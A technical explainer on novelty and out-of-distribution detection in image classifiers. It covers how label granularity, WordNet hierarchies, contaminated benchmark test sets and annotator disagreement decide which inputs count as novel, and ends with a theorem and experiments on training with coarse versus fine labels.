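# How label sets and class hierarchies decide what counts as a novel class

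## What a novelty detector does and what it is compared against

A novelty detector is a rule that flags inputs belonging to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. Engineers add these rules to image classifiers, driving software and other systems that encounter things missing from their training data. If a classifier was trained on photographs of dogs and vehicles, but none of them showed a whippet, should the detector flag a photograph of a whippet?

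Whether the detector should flag a new photograph as novel depends on how the engineer labelled the training photographs. Suppose the new photograph shows a dog that is not a beagle, poodle or husky. If the two classes were "dog" and "vehicle", "dog" would be correct and a flag would be a false alarm. If the engineer had split the dogs into beagles, poodles and huskies, every available answer would be wrong and a flag would be right. The only difference is the *label set*, the list of classes the classifier chooses among. Classes on the list are *familiar*, and all others are *novel*. The *granularity* of the list is how finely it divides things, from "animal" down to "beagle".

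What a detector counts as novel matters in practice because a flag is often a request for a person to step in. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) want a self-driving car to alert its driver and hand over control when it detects an object absent from its training and cannot make a safe decision. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that learning agents in general ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that such an agent can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. However, the proof assumes a measure of distance between situations, which the agent uses to judge which situations resemble its past ones.

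The same question arises in work on AI research assistants. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) calls for agents that recognise when a task is beyond their competence and ask the researcher a specific question. It suggests a detection benchmark built from descriptions of research tasks, but someone would first have to decide which tasks count as familiar. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires. It classifies every decision as either "novel", where a person must step in, or "routine", where the agent carries on, though it acknowledges that novelty is really a spectrum.

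### Scores and thresholds

A classifier computes one number for each class, the *logit*, which is higher the better the input fits the class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)],

so that all the probabilities are positive and add up to one. If the whippet gets a logit of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "vehicle", softmax gives 95% to "dog" and 5% to "vehicle".

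To detect novelty, the designer adds a familiarity score and a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores below the threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the simplest score available, the classifier's probability for its top class, known as the *maximum softmax probability*. The detector accepts the whippet as familiar with a threshold of 90% but flags it with a threshold of 97%.

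Softmax can give a strange input a high score because it divides 100% among the listed classes whatever the input is, and the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier's top probability averaged 91%. They still found the score useful, because familiar inputs tend to score even higher. A score of 91% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what familiar inputs usually score.

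The granularity of the labels already affects the score. Suppose the engineer replaces "dog" with three breeds that look alike, and a familiar dog gets a logit of 4 for each breed and 1 for "vehicle". The top probability drops to 33%, although the evidence for a dog is as strong as before. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) identifies this weakness of the maximum softmax probability when classes are similar and overlap, and proposes using the largest logit instead, which stays at 4 in this example. The largest logit beat the maximum softmax probability on large datasets of objects and of scenes.

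Setting the threshold is a separate step. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) studied agents in games and simulated robot tasks that yield control to an expert when their confidence falls too low. They ran a deliberately under-trained version of each agent on the training tasks, collected its confidence scores, and tried every tenth percentile of those scores as a threshold. They kept the threshold that earned the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for the expert's help. The choice of threshold therefore depends on the size of that penalty as well as on the distribution of the scores.

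### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each possible threshold, the curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar against the share of novel inputs that it accepts. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, the area under the curve is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random novel one. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

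In a small example, three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three novel inputs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. There are nine ways to pair a familiar input with a novel one, and the familiar input scores higher in all of them except the pair with 0.6 and 0.7. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of about 89%.

AUROC is calculated without a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. But a good AUROC does not determine how a detector will behave in use, when it needs a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 misses the novel input that scored 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.75 catches that input but wrongly flags the familiar one that scored 0.6, and no threshold avoids both mistakes.

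To compute AUROC, someone must first sort the test inputs into familiar and novel. Suppose the 0.7 belongs to the whippet, and the person who built the test decides that a whippet counts as a dog. Now there are four familiar inputs and two novel ones, and all eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 100% even though the detector and its scores haven't changed.

The sorting can take many hours of manual work. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test set of 31,807 images from 637 classes, all meant to be novel to a standard image classifier. After discarding candidate classes by rule, they spent 20 hours choosing among the rest by hand and 6 more removing images that might be mislabelled. On this set, the largest logit reached an average AUROC of 80.5% across 13 networks, compared with 79.8% for the maximum softmax probability. Newer scores lost most of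 the advantage they had shown on an earlier test set.

### New classes and new appearances

The usual rule for sorting test inputs distinguishes two ways they can differ from the training data. *Semantic shift* is a change in which classes appear. Formally, the new data and the training data have no classes in common. *Covariate shift* is a change in how inputs look while the classes stay the same. The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. A change in class proportions, such as many more vehicles and fewer dogs, is neither, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats it separately as label shift.

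Two research communities study semantic shift under different names. In *open-set recognition*, a system must classify inputs from the familiar classes correctly and detect inputs from any other class. *Out-of-distribution detection* usually has the same aim, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues explain in their survey, and the two communities differ mostly in how they build their tests. Open-set researchers tend to split one dataset by class, for instance training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back the other four as novel. Out-of-distribution researchers treat one dataset as familiar and other datasets as novel, after making sure that no class occurs in both. "Novelty detector" covers both kinds of system here.

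Under this convention, a detector should not flag a covariate shift because, according to *COOkeD* (2025), the classifier should be able to handle a known class in new lighting or a new style. The survey allows exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model may be right to refuse anything that departs from its training data.

The definitions of covariate shift and semantic shift both refer to the label y, which ranges over the classes the designer listed. A whippet is therefore a covariate shift for a classifier that lists "dog" and a semantic shift for one that lists only beagles, poodles and huskies.

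Detectors do not distinguish a novel class from a change in appearance very well either. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a familiar class, and the classifier still named it correctly with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, two recent detectors, ViM and ReAct, ranked the picture as more familiar than 99% of the novel-class images; afterwards the figure was about 61%. The pattern held when they compared sketches of familiar classes with photographs of novel ones. All nine detectors they tried scored below 50% AUROC, which means that they usually rated a photograph of a novel class as more familiar than a sketch of a familiar one. A high score on a test set can thus reflect a difference in appearance. *COOkeD* notes that the test sets the field calls "far" differ from the training images in appearance as well as class, which makes them easier to tell apart.

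In some recent work, the detector's task is to flag inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not the inputs belong to a known class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this *failure detection*. The detector should accept a whippet that the dog-and-vehicle classifier labels "dog" and flag one that it labels "vehicle". Maximum softmax probability, the oldest score they tested, did best at this task.

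### Class hierarchies and the standard datasets

To describe how "whippet" relates to "dog", researchers arrange classes in a tree, or *class hierarchy*. Here is one with six nodes:

- object
  - dog
    - beagle
    - whippet
  - vehicle
    - truck

Each line is a node, and an edge joins it to its parent, the broader class directly above it. "Object" is the root. "Beagle", "whippet" and "truck" are leaves because they have nothing below them, and the other three are internal nodes. The ancestors of "whippet" are "dog" and "object", and the descendants of "dog" are "beagle" and "whippet". The lowest ancestor that "whippet" shares with "beagle" is "dog", and the lowest it shares with "truck" is "object". The *hop distance* of a novel class is the number of edges from it up to such a shared ancestor, and is one way to grade how novel the class is.

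A label set is a selection of nodes from such a tree. The designer may pick "dog" and "vehicle", or "beagle" and "truck". Picking both "dog" and "beagle" is a problem because a photograph of a beagle then has two correct labels.

Most large image datasets take their class hierarchy from WordNet, a database that links English words to sets of synonyms and connects those sets through semantic relations (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). Each set, called a *synset*, stands for one concept. Class hierarchies use the "is a kind of" relation, and papers often call an ancestor in the hierarchy a *hypernym* and a descendant a *hyponym*.

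ImageNet-21K contains 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 classes, each of which is a node in WordNet. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) trace the path to one class as animal, vertebrate, bird, aquatic bird, swan. Each picture has a single label, which is not always the most specific one that applies. For example, the paper shows two pictures of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal".

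**ImageNet-1K**, a subset of 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images, is the usual source of familiar classes in large-scale tests. Its makers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, avoided the overlap by choosing classes so that none is an ancestor of another (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). For the first competition, in 2010, they drew classes at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has contained 120 breeds since. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts only three classes of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver) and remarks that the motive for the exact selection is not entirely clear.

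**CIFAR-10** (Krizhevsky, 2009) is much smaller and coarser, with all dogs in one class. It contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: aircraft, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, boats and trucks.

iNaturalist is an image dataset for classifying species. Researchers often use its images as the novel inputs for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky object that its domain is too narrow to represent the variety of inputs a deployed system would receive.

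## How the label set decides which inputs count as novel

The condition for semantic shift is Y_train ∩ Y_new = ∅, where Y_train and Y_new are the sets of labels in the training data and the new data. A researcher can check this by comparing two lists of names, without looking at any pictures. The check works as long as both lists use the same name for the same thing, but datasets from different makers often use different names.

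CIFAR-10 has one class for cats. Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, has three: tabby cat, Persian cat and Egyptian cat. None of these names is on CIFAR-10's list, so a test that pairs the two datasets treats a Persian cat as novel and counts it as an error if the detector accepts it. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Easwaran and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to granularity, meaning that the two datasets label the same animals at different levels of detail.

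The same problem occurs with dogs, which are a CIFAR-10 class. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found six dog breeds in Tiny-ImageNet, including Chihuahua and standard poodle. In all, about 15% of Tiny-ImageNet's test images show something from a CIFAR-10 class. They counted those images as familiar and reran three published detectors. Among other measures, they reported FPR95, the share of novel images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones (lower is better). The detectors accepted at most 1.6% of the novel images on the old split and between 51% and 69% on the new one, and their AUROC fell from above 99% to about 90%.

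A worked example shows how the change can be so large. Suppose each dataset supplies 10,000 test images, and a detector has learned only to tell which dataset an image comes from. On the old split it makes no mistakes. On the new split, the familiar side has 11,500 images, of which 1,500 come from Tiny-ImageNet. To accept 95% of the familiar side, or 10,925 images, the detector has to accept 925 of those 1,500. It can't tell them from the rest of Tiny-ImageNet, so it accepts the same share of the novel images, about 62%. Some published detectors accepted more than that, and others less. This fits the explanation that Yang, Wang and colleagues give, that the detectors were responding to low-level differences between the datasets and not to what the pictures show. Researchers still use the new split. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025),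 for example, sorts five test datasets this way.

Both teams also tried to repair the mismatch during training, when the detector learns from labelled pictures and a large unlabelled pool. Yang, Wang and colleagues group all the pictures by visual similarity. If the share of a group that carries one label passes a threshold, its unlabelled pictures get that label too. Fang and colleagues link each picture to its most similar neighbours, cut the weak links and label the resulting groups in much the same way. An unlabelled picture of a Persian cat can then get the label "cat" because it resembles the labelled cats. But someone has to choose the threshold, and visual similarity alone doesn't determine whether a lynx should get that label as well.

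### How a new label can relate to a familiar one

Comparing the meanings of classes instead of their names resolves the case of the tabby, whose class is *narrower* than a familiar one. Every tabby is a cat, so a classifier that lists "cat" has a correct answer and the detector should accept the picture. Some test sets still include narrower classes as novel. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that ImageNet-O, a collection of supposedly novel images that a classifier had labelled with high confidence, includes "pastry dough" although "dough" is an ImageNet-1K class.

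If a class is *broader* than one in the label set, its name isn't enough to tell whether a picture is novel. "Frozen dessert" covers ice cream, which ImageNet-1K lists, and sorbet, which it doesn't. A picture with that label is familiar if it shows ice cream and novel if it shows sorbet, so whoever builds the test has to check every picture or drop the class.

*Siblings* are classes that share a parent class, with neither containing the other. If a classifier has learned "dog" and meets a cat, the cat usually counts as novel. But even among apparent siblings, the answer can depend on how a label is worded. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, decided many such cases while building a test set for ImageNet-1K. They counted the northern elephant seal as novel because the nearest familiar class is "sea lion" and, among other biological differences, sea lions have ears and elephant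 seals don't. They decided that the Sumatran orangutan could not count as novel, because the label of the familiar class includes both the scientific name of the Bornean species and the plain word "orangutan", which fits both species. If ImageNet's makers had used only the scientific name, the Sumatran orangutan would have been a sibling.

Some classes *cut across* each other because they divide things by different criteria. "Herbivore" groups animals by diet and "cattle" by kind. Some pictures of herbivores show cattle, but a search for broader and narrower classes misses this overlap because WordNet doesn't place either class above the other. Similarly, most "police dog" pictures show German shepherds, but WordNet places "police dog" neither above nor below any other dog class. Whether a picture from such a class counts as novel depends on what it shows, as it does for a broader class.

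ImageNet-1K itself contains such overlaps. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked experts to review its 269 classes of wild animals, and the experts judged that 11.9% of them overlap with another class. For example, the class "tusker" means an elephant with long tusks, and most tuskers are African elephants, which have their own class. "Meerkat" and "mongoose" are also separate classes, although a meerkat is a mongoose. ImageNet's makers had tried to avoid such overlaps, but a check against WordNet can find only the ones that WordNet records.

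Other pairs have separate meanings but appear together in photographs. An aqualung is a breathing apparatus and a scuba diver is a person, and the two are far apart in WordNet. But nearly every ImageNet photograph of an aqualung shows a diver wearing it, and "scuba diver" is a familiar class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein follow the rule that a picture is novel only if it contains no object from any familiar class, even in the background. A photograph of a diver wearing an aqualung therefore counts as familiar, even if it is labeled "aqualung".

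Finally, two classes can be *indistinguishable in a photograph*. A viola is larger than a violin, but few people can tell which one they are looking at unless the two are side by side. A viola is novel in meaning to a classifier that lists only "violin", but its appearance gives a detector little evidence of that. The person labelling the test images has the same difficulty, so "viola" pictures are likely to include some violins. A fair test should leave such pairs out.

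*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) describes an extreme case from the relabelling of ImageNet-1K. The Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder are not closely related and live on different continents, but they have evolved to look almost the same. The annotators relied on evidence from outside the photograph to correct one label from viper to sidewinder, after a reverse image search led them to the photographer, a wildlife biologist based in Utah.

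### Familiar objects in test sets of novel images

Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the usual novel test sets for ImageNet-1K and checked how many showed objects from familiar classes, which these sets should not contain. They left out images they found unclear.

| Test set | Source of the images | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
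| Species | 1,316 species from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | classes chosen by distance in WordNet | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | classes chosen by distance in WordNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | filtered classes from ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | random classes from ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 OpenSet | 2010 competition classes absent in 2012 | 26.9% |
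| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images chosen to be hard | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | images that people judged to be novel | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images, each rate has a margin of error of at most about five points either way, which is small compared with most of the rates. Part of the contamination comes from overlap between the class lists. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fall under the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom". The rest is incidental, as when a table knife lies next to a plate or the stripes in a texture picture belong to a zebra. Even after an earlier team removed four overlapping patterns, such as "honeycombed", from Textures, about 20% of the remaining images showed a familiar object.

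Besides adding noise, the contamination penalises the better detectors. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a photograph from Places shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A strong classifier recognises the pole, a familiar class, and its high confidence counts as an error, while a weaker classifier that recognises nothing has low confidence, which counts as correctly detecting a novel image. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's "errors" were images that contained a familiar object. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from four test sets, FPR95 fell for both detectors they compared, in some cases by more than half, and it fell further for the more elaborate one.

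Their own test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses on screen to remind them of likely matches among the 1,000 familiar classes, and dropped every image they found ambiguous. They see no way to automate this, since a program that could filter out the familiar objects would already solve the task being tested.

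### Dogs, vehicles and a cat

Bitterwolf and colleagues treat sibling classes as novel after checking the biology. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that it can be unclear whether a sibling is novel even when everyone agrees on what the image shows.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained on pictures labeled "dog" or "vehicle". A rule that separates dogs from vehicles fits those pictures perfectly, and so does a rule that separates animals from vehicles. Under the dog rule, a cat belongs to neither class and is novel. Under the animal rule, it belongs to the same class as the dogs and only looks different from them. They call this second reading a *semantically-grounded covariate shift* and compare it to a dataset in which one subgroup of a class happens to dominate.

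Luccioni and Rolnick found that 62% of the validation pictures in ImageNet-1K's "jay" class show the blue jay, one of 49 species of jay, many of which look radically different. A photograph of a Sichuan jay counts as familiar because the class is named "jay". If ImageNet's makers had named it "blue jay", the same photograph would count as novel, and they could have kept those 62% of the pictures in the class.

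The formal definitions don't settle whether the cat is a covariate or a semantic shift. Covariate shift requires the label probabilities P(y|x) to stay the same, but the training data contain no cats, so they don't fix any value of P(y|x) for a picture of a cat. The designer has to supply that value, and the choice determines the type of shift even though the picture, the training data and the classifier stay the same. If the designer decides that the first class means "animal", a cat gets that label with certainty and the shift is covariate. If the designer decides that it means "dog", no listed label is right and the shift is semantic.

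The class name "dog" is a good reason to treat a cat as novel when the aim is to give users what they want. If an airport wants a system that finds dogs, the system should flag cats. The name is a weaker guide to what a detector could have learned, because an ordinary classifier receives a number in place of the name, and that number would be the same if the class were called "animal". A test that marks the cat as novel therefore requires the detector to make a distinction it was never shown.

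The argument is strongest when the label set is small and its classes are far apart. With more classes, the training pictures rule out more of the broad meanings a label could have. For example, a classifier that must separate beagles from huskies can't treat both as "dog". So the line between semantic and covariate shift depends partly on which other classes the designer included.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky turn this into a procedure. They find the common ancestors of every pair of familiar classes, then move each familiar class up the tree until it is one level below the first ancestor it shares with another. Suppose the earlier tree of dogs and vehicles also has "poodle" under "dog", and the familiar classes are "beagle" and "truck". Their only shared ancestor is "object", so "beagle" moves up to "dog" and "truck" to "vehicle", and a poodle counts as familiar. If "whippet" is added to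 the familiar classes, it shares the ancestor "dog" with "beagle", so neither can move up. The poodle is now novel because the designer added a class to which it doesn't belong.

By the same reasoning, an unseen dog breed is a fair novel class for ImageNet-1K, which has classes for 120 breeds, but not for CIFAR-10, which has a single "dog" class.

The designer chooses to use the most general reading, and could equally read the labels literally or settle on something in between. The procedure is cautious because any class that is novel under the most general reading is also novel under the narrower ones.

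### How ImageNet-OOD avoids the disputed cases

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky applied this procedure when they built ImageNet-OOD. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of the familiar images, to leave fewer differences in appearance for a detector to use. They then removed every kind of class whose status was in doubt.

1. They removed the 1,000 familiar classes together with all of their broader and narrower classes.
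2. They removed everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes biological ranks with everyday categories such as "herbivore" there, and its links are unreliable. This left 5,074 candidate classes.
3. They compared the candidates with the familiar classes by eye. Checking every candidate against every familiar class would have taken more than five million comparisons, so they looked only at classes with the same direct parent. For "microwave", these were other kitchen appliances such as "food processor" and "coffee maker". That cut the candidates to 2,874 and the comparisons to 13,831, and from these they selected 1,000 classes.
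4. They moved the familiar classes up to their most general boundary, as described above, and dropped any candidate that now fell inside one.
5. They examined the 1,000 remaining images that a neural network rated as most similar to ImageNet-1K images, and removed classes and single images that they could not tell apart from familiar ones.

The third step relies on the assumption that classes in different parts of the tree rarely look alike. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are a counterexample, and only the similarity check in the last step removed "aqualung". Of the 1,000 selected classes, 637 remained.

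Because ImageNet-OOD is this clean, it no longer covers the disputed cases. Its published list includes abattoirs, staplers, sandwiches and swords. A few human classes, such as nurses and astronauts, survived the removal of organisms. The list has no other animals, so it has no unseen dog breeds or birds. Luccioni and Rolnick count 398 animal classes among the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, 127 of them domestic breeds. ImageNet-OOD therefore contains no close relative for almost two fifths of the familiar classes. Detectors reach an AUROC of about 80% on it, which is a reasonable guide to how well they notice an unfamiliar kitchen appliance but a poor one to how well they notice an unfamiliar dog breed.

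NINCO made the opposite choice. It took 35 of its 64 classes from Species and researched each one to decide whether it was novel. The test keeps some of the difficult animals, but its results depend on judgments like those about the orangutan and the elephant seal, which another team might disagree with.

### How far annotators agree

These tests all depend on people being able to tell what a picture shows and whether it belongs to a familiar class. Several teams have measured how reliably people can do this, mostly on ImageNet-1K's validation set, the 50,000 images set aside for evaluating classifiers.

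Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 wildlife experts to check the 13,450 validation images of wild animals. The experts found 12.3% of the labels wrong and 11.5% of the classes unclear. Their agreement averaged 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is fairly high, but even these specialists, who had graduate training, had to decide what the classes meant. One of them wrote about the word "cricket", which in its narrow sense covers one family of insects and in its broad sense also covers katydids, known in Britain as bush-crickets. The expert concluded that whether a katydid is a cricket will "depend upon where the classification boundary is set".

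The class "black-footed ferret" is named for a rare and endangered animal, but 48 of its 50 validation images are wrong, and almost all of those show pet ferrets, a different species. If the training images have the same fault, a classifier will have learned pet ferrets under the name of the wild species. A photograph of a pet ferret would then count as novel under the label set, even though the classifier had trained on many similar images. A photograph of a real black-footed ferret would count as known, even though the classifier had seen few of them. The audit covered only the validation images, so it is not known how many training images have this fault.

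Agreement is no better on the full range of classes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports a review in which at least two experts judged each image, and they agreed on 77% of the images. An algorithm had already flagged nearly half of the reviewed images as probable errors, so agreement on ordinary images may well be higher. The review also raised the estimated share of wrong labels in the validation set from about 6% to nearly 20%, because it found errors that the algorithm had missed.

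Estimates of how many images have more than one correct label vary even more. Volkov and colleagues list four earlier audits with rates between 11.0% and 21.6%, and report 33.3% themselves. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the 1,000 classes, reports roughly 40%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an earlier study with a range of 40–60%. Some of the spread arises because the audits covered different parts of the dataset. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), one audit relabelled a balanced 40% of the validation set, while another set out to correct all of it.

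The instructions given to annotators can also affect which inputs count as novel. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and first asked them to label every visible object from the 1,000 classes. The annotators began to zoom in and find things only a few dozen pixels wide, such as a T-shirt and a sock in a photograph of a fountain. The labels then depended on how hard each person had looked, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight. If a picture counts as novel only when it contains no familiar object, even in the background, then under the first rule a sock too small to notice without zooming in would make the picture familiar.

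Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of the validation images show no ImageNet-1K class. These images should count as novel, although ImageNet labels them with a familiar class. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), at the same university, turned them into a new test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They started from 2,597 images that the relabelling had left without a class because annotators had marked them as either "no ImageNet-1k class" or "uncertain". Two new annotators judged each image independently, with access to a description from a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and lists of easily confused classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image got a verdict only if all three agreed.

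They confirmed 655 images (25.2%) as novel, found a familiar class in 962 (37.0%), and left 980 (37.7%) undecided. Even among the 474 images that the first team had firmly marked as "no ImageNet-1k class", the second team found a familiar class in 41.6%. The second team had more evidence, so this figure does not measure disagreement between equally informed annotators. It does show that a trained annotator's judgment that an image belongs to none of 1,000 classes is weak evidence on its own.

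More than half of the confirmed novel images (54.7%) are close siblings of the class ImageNet's makers had filed them under: another breed, another species of the same genus or a nearly identical instrument. The set therefore contains many of the cases that ImageNet-OOD leaves out, and detectors do much worse on it. Rozumnyi and colleagues paired one strong classifier with 21 detectors and reported the best result on each test set. The best FPR95 was 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set. The new set has only 655 images, so its figure could be off by almost four points, but that is far too little to explain the gap.

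The gap probably has causes besides close siblings. The people who checked ImageNet's labels had misjudged every image in the new set, so the set consists of pictures that are easy to mistake for a familiar class. The images also come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences between datasets.

The new test leaves out the 980 undecided images, just as NINCO leaves out images judged ambiguous. But a detector in use has to accept or flag every image, including the ambiguous ones.

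## How the detail of the training labels limits what a network can notice

Training a classifier on the labels "dog" and "vehicle" doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a beagle from a husky, because both are labelled "dog". If it never learns such differences, a detector built on it may be unable to tell an unseen breed from the breeds in its training photographs. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this idea for simple classifiers and then tested it on photographs.

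### The differences between class averages

In the theorem, each input is a point, which is a list of numbers, and each class is a cloud of points around an average, the *class mean*. All the clouds are normal distributions with the same spread in every direction. Suppose each input has two numbers, with dogs centred on (2, 0) and vehicles on (−2, 0). The first number separates the classes. The second has the same distribution in both classes, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

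Long and colleagues take the differences between the class means and collect every direction that can be built from them. They call the result the *semantic difference space*. For k classes with means μ₁ to μ_k, it is

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k}.

In the example, the only difference is (4, 0), so S is the horizontal axis. Long and colleagues call the directions at right angles to S the *covariate space*, which here is the vertical axis.

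The theorem concerns linear classifiers, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of the input numbers. If the means of two classes differ only in the remainder, a trained linear classifier produces the same distribution of outputs for both. A new breed centred on (2, 3) therefore has the same distribution of probabilities as the familiar dogs, and no score calculated from those probabilities can separate them.

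The proof follows a single weight through training. Training reduces a loss with two parts: one penalises a low probability for the correct class, and the other penalises large weights. A weight on the vertical number can't help to predict the label. Under the assumptions of the proof, the first part of the loss never pushes such a weight away from zero, and the second part keeps shrinking it. If the weight starts at w, the learning rate is η and the strength of the penalty is λ, then after n steps its size is at most

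(1 − ηλ)^(n/2) |w|,

which approaches zero as training continues. When the useful direction is slanted, the proof first rotates the axes to line up with it, which doesn't affect training.

Besides the identical round clouds, the proof assumes that the classifier's average probability for each class stays at 1/k throughout training. It also assumes that a class's probability tends to rise with any input number that has a positive weight for that class, and to fall with any that has a negative one. Long and colleagues make this second assumption as a simplification, because the exact relationship is hard to calculate. The proof also needs the penalty on large weights, without which it no longer shows that the useless weights go to zero.

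The number of classes limits how many directions the classifier can respond to, since k class means have at most k − 1 independent differences. Two classes give one direction, while 1,000 classes can give up to 999. A coarser label set for the same inputs can only shrink S or leave it unchanged, because the mean of a merged class is a weighted average of the old means.

### Splitting the dog class

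Suppose the designer splits "dog" into "beagle", centred on (2, 1), and "husky", centred on (2, −1). The differences between the three means span the whole plane, so nothing is left in the remainder. The classifier has to use the vertical number, so a new breed that differs in that number can now affect its output.

Whether a detector catches the new breed depends on where the breed lies. If the three classes are equally common and the spread is 1 in every direction, the ideal classifier gives a typical beagle at (2, 1) a probability of 88% for "beagle". A new breed at (2, 0) lies halfway between the two familiar breeds and gets about 50% for each, so its maximum softmax probability is low and a detector can flag it. A new breed at (2, 3) lies on the beagle side of the boundary and gets more than 99% for "beagle". Because it is further from the boundary than a typical beagle, the detector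 gives it a higher familiarity score.

A difference within S is therefore necessary for detection in this setting but not sufficient, because detection also depends on the choice of score. A detector that measures distance to the nearest class mean has the opposite weakness in this example. The breed at (2, 3) is 2 units from the beagle mean, further than about 86% of beagles, so it stands out. The breed at (2, 0) is only 1 unit away, closer than most beagles, so the detector would accept it.

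Long and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with four numbers per input. Four familiar classes differed only in the first two numbers, and a fixed rotation mixed all four numbers to hide the useful directions. When a novel class differed from a familiar one only in the last two numbers, three detectors scored between 49.5% and 51.6% AUROC, about the same as chance. When the novel class also differed in the first two, they scored between 73% and 80%. That class lay midway between two familiar ones, like the breed at (2, 0). They did not test a novel class that lay beyond the familiar ones, like the breed at (2, 3).

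### A weaker result for deep networks

Image classifiers are not linear, so Long and colleagues give a second theorem for nonlinear models. They define S as the features that the true label depends on, such as ear shape and coat texture when the labels are breeds, and the remainder as everything else, such as lighting. The theorem limits how strongly the model's output can respond to a feature in the remainder, and this limit tightens as the training loss falls towards zero.

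This theorem assumes that the features are statistically independent of each other and that the model's response to the feature in question is constant across the region of inputs being analysed. These conditions are demanding. Ear shape and coat texture, for example, are hardly independent in real dogs. Long and colleagues therefore describe the result as a conceptual extension of the linear case and not a full account of how deep networks train.

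The formula also divides by the probability that a training input falls in the region, so the limit is too loose to rule out much where training inputs are rare. A linear classifier that ignores a direction ignores it everywhere, but a deep network could ignore a feature in ordinary photographs and still respond to it in unusual ones. Novel inputs are often unusual, so the second theorem's limit is loosest for many of the inputs a detector is meant to catch.

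### Training on one dog class or on 100 breeds

The clearest test on photographs uses the dogs in ImageNet-1K, which Long and colleagues count as 126 classes (other counts give 120 breeds). They picked 100 of these at random and trained two networks from scratch. One learned all 100 as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things, and the other learned the 100 breeds as separate classes. Both then had to tell photographs of the 100 breeds from those of the 26 that neither had trained on.

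With maximum softmax probability as the score, the first network reached an AUROC of 51.4% and the second reached 74.0%. All 15 detectors that Long and colleagues tried scored between 50% and 53% on the first network, and between 58.9% and 76.5% on the second. The gap between the networks was almost the same when the team repeated the training with nine random seeds and when they drew new sets of breeds.

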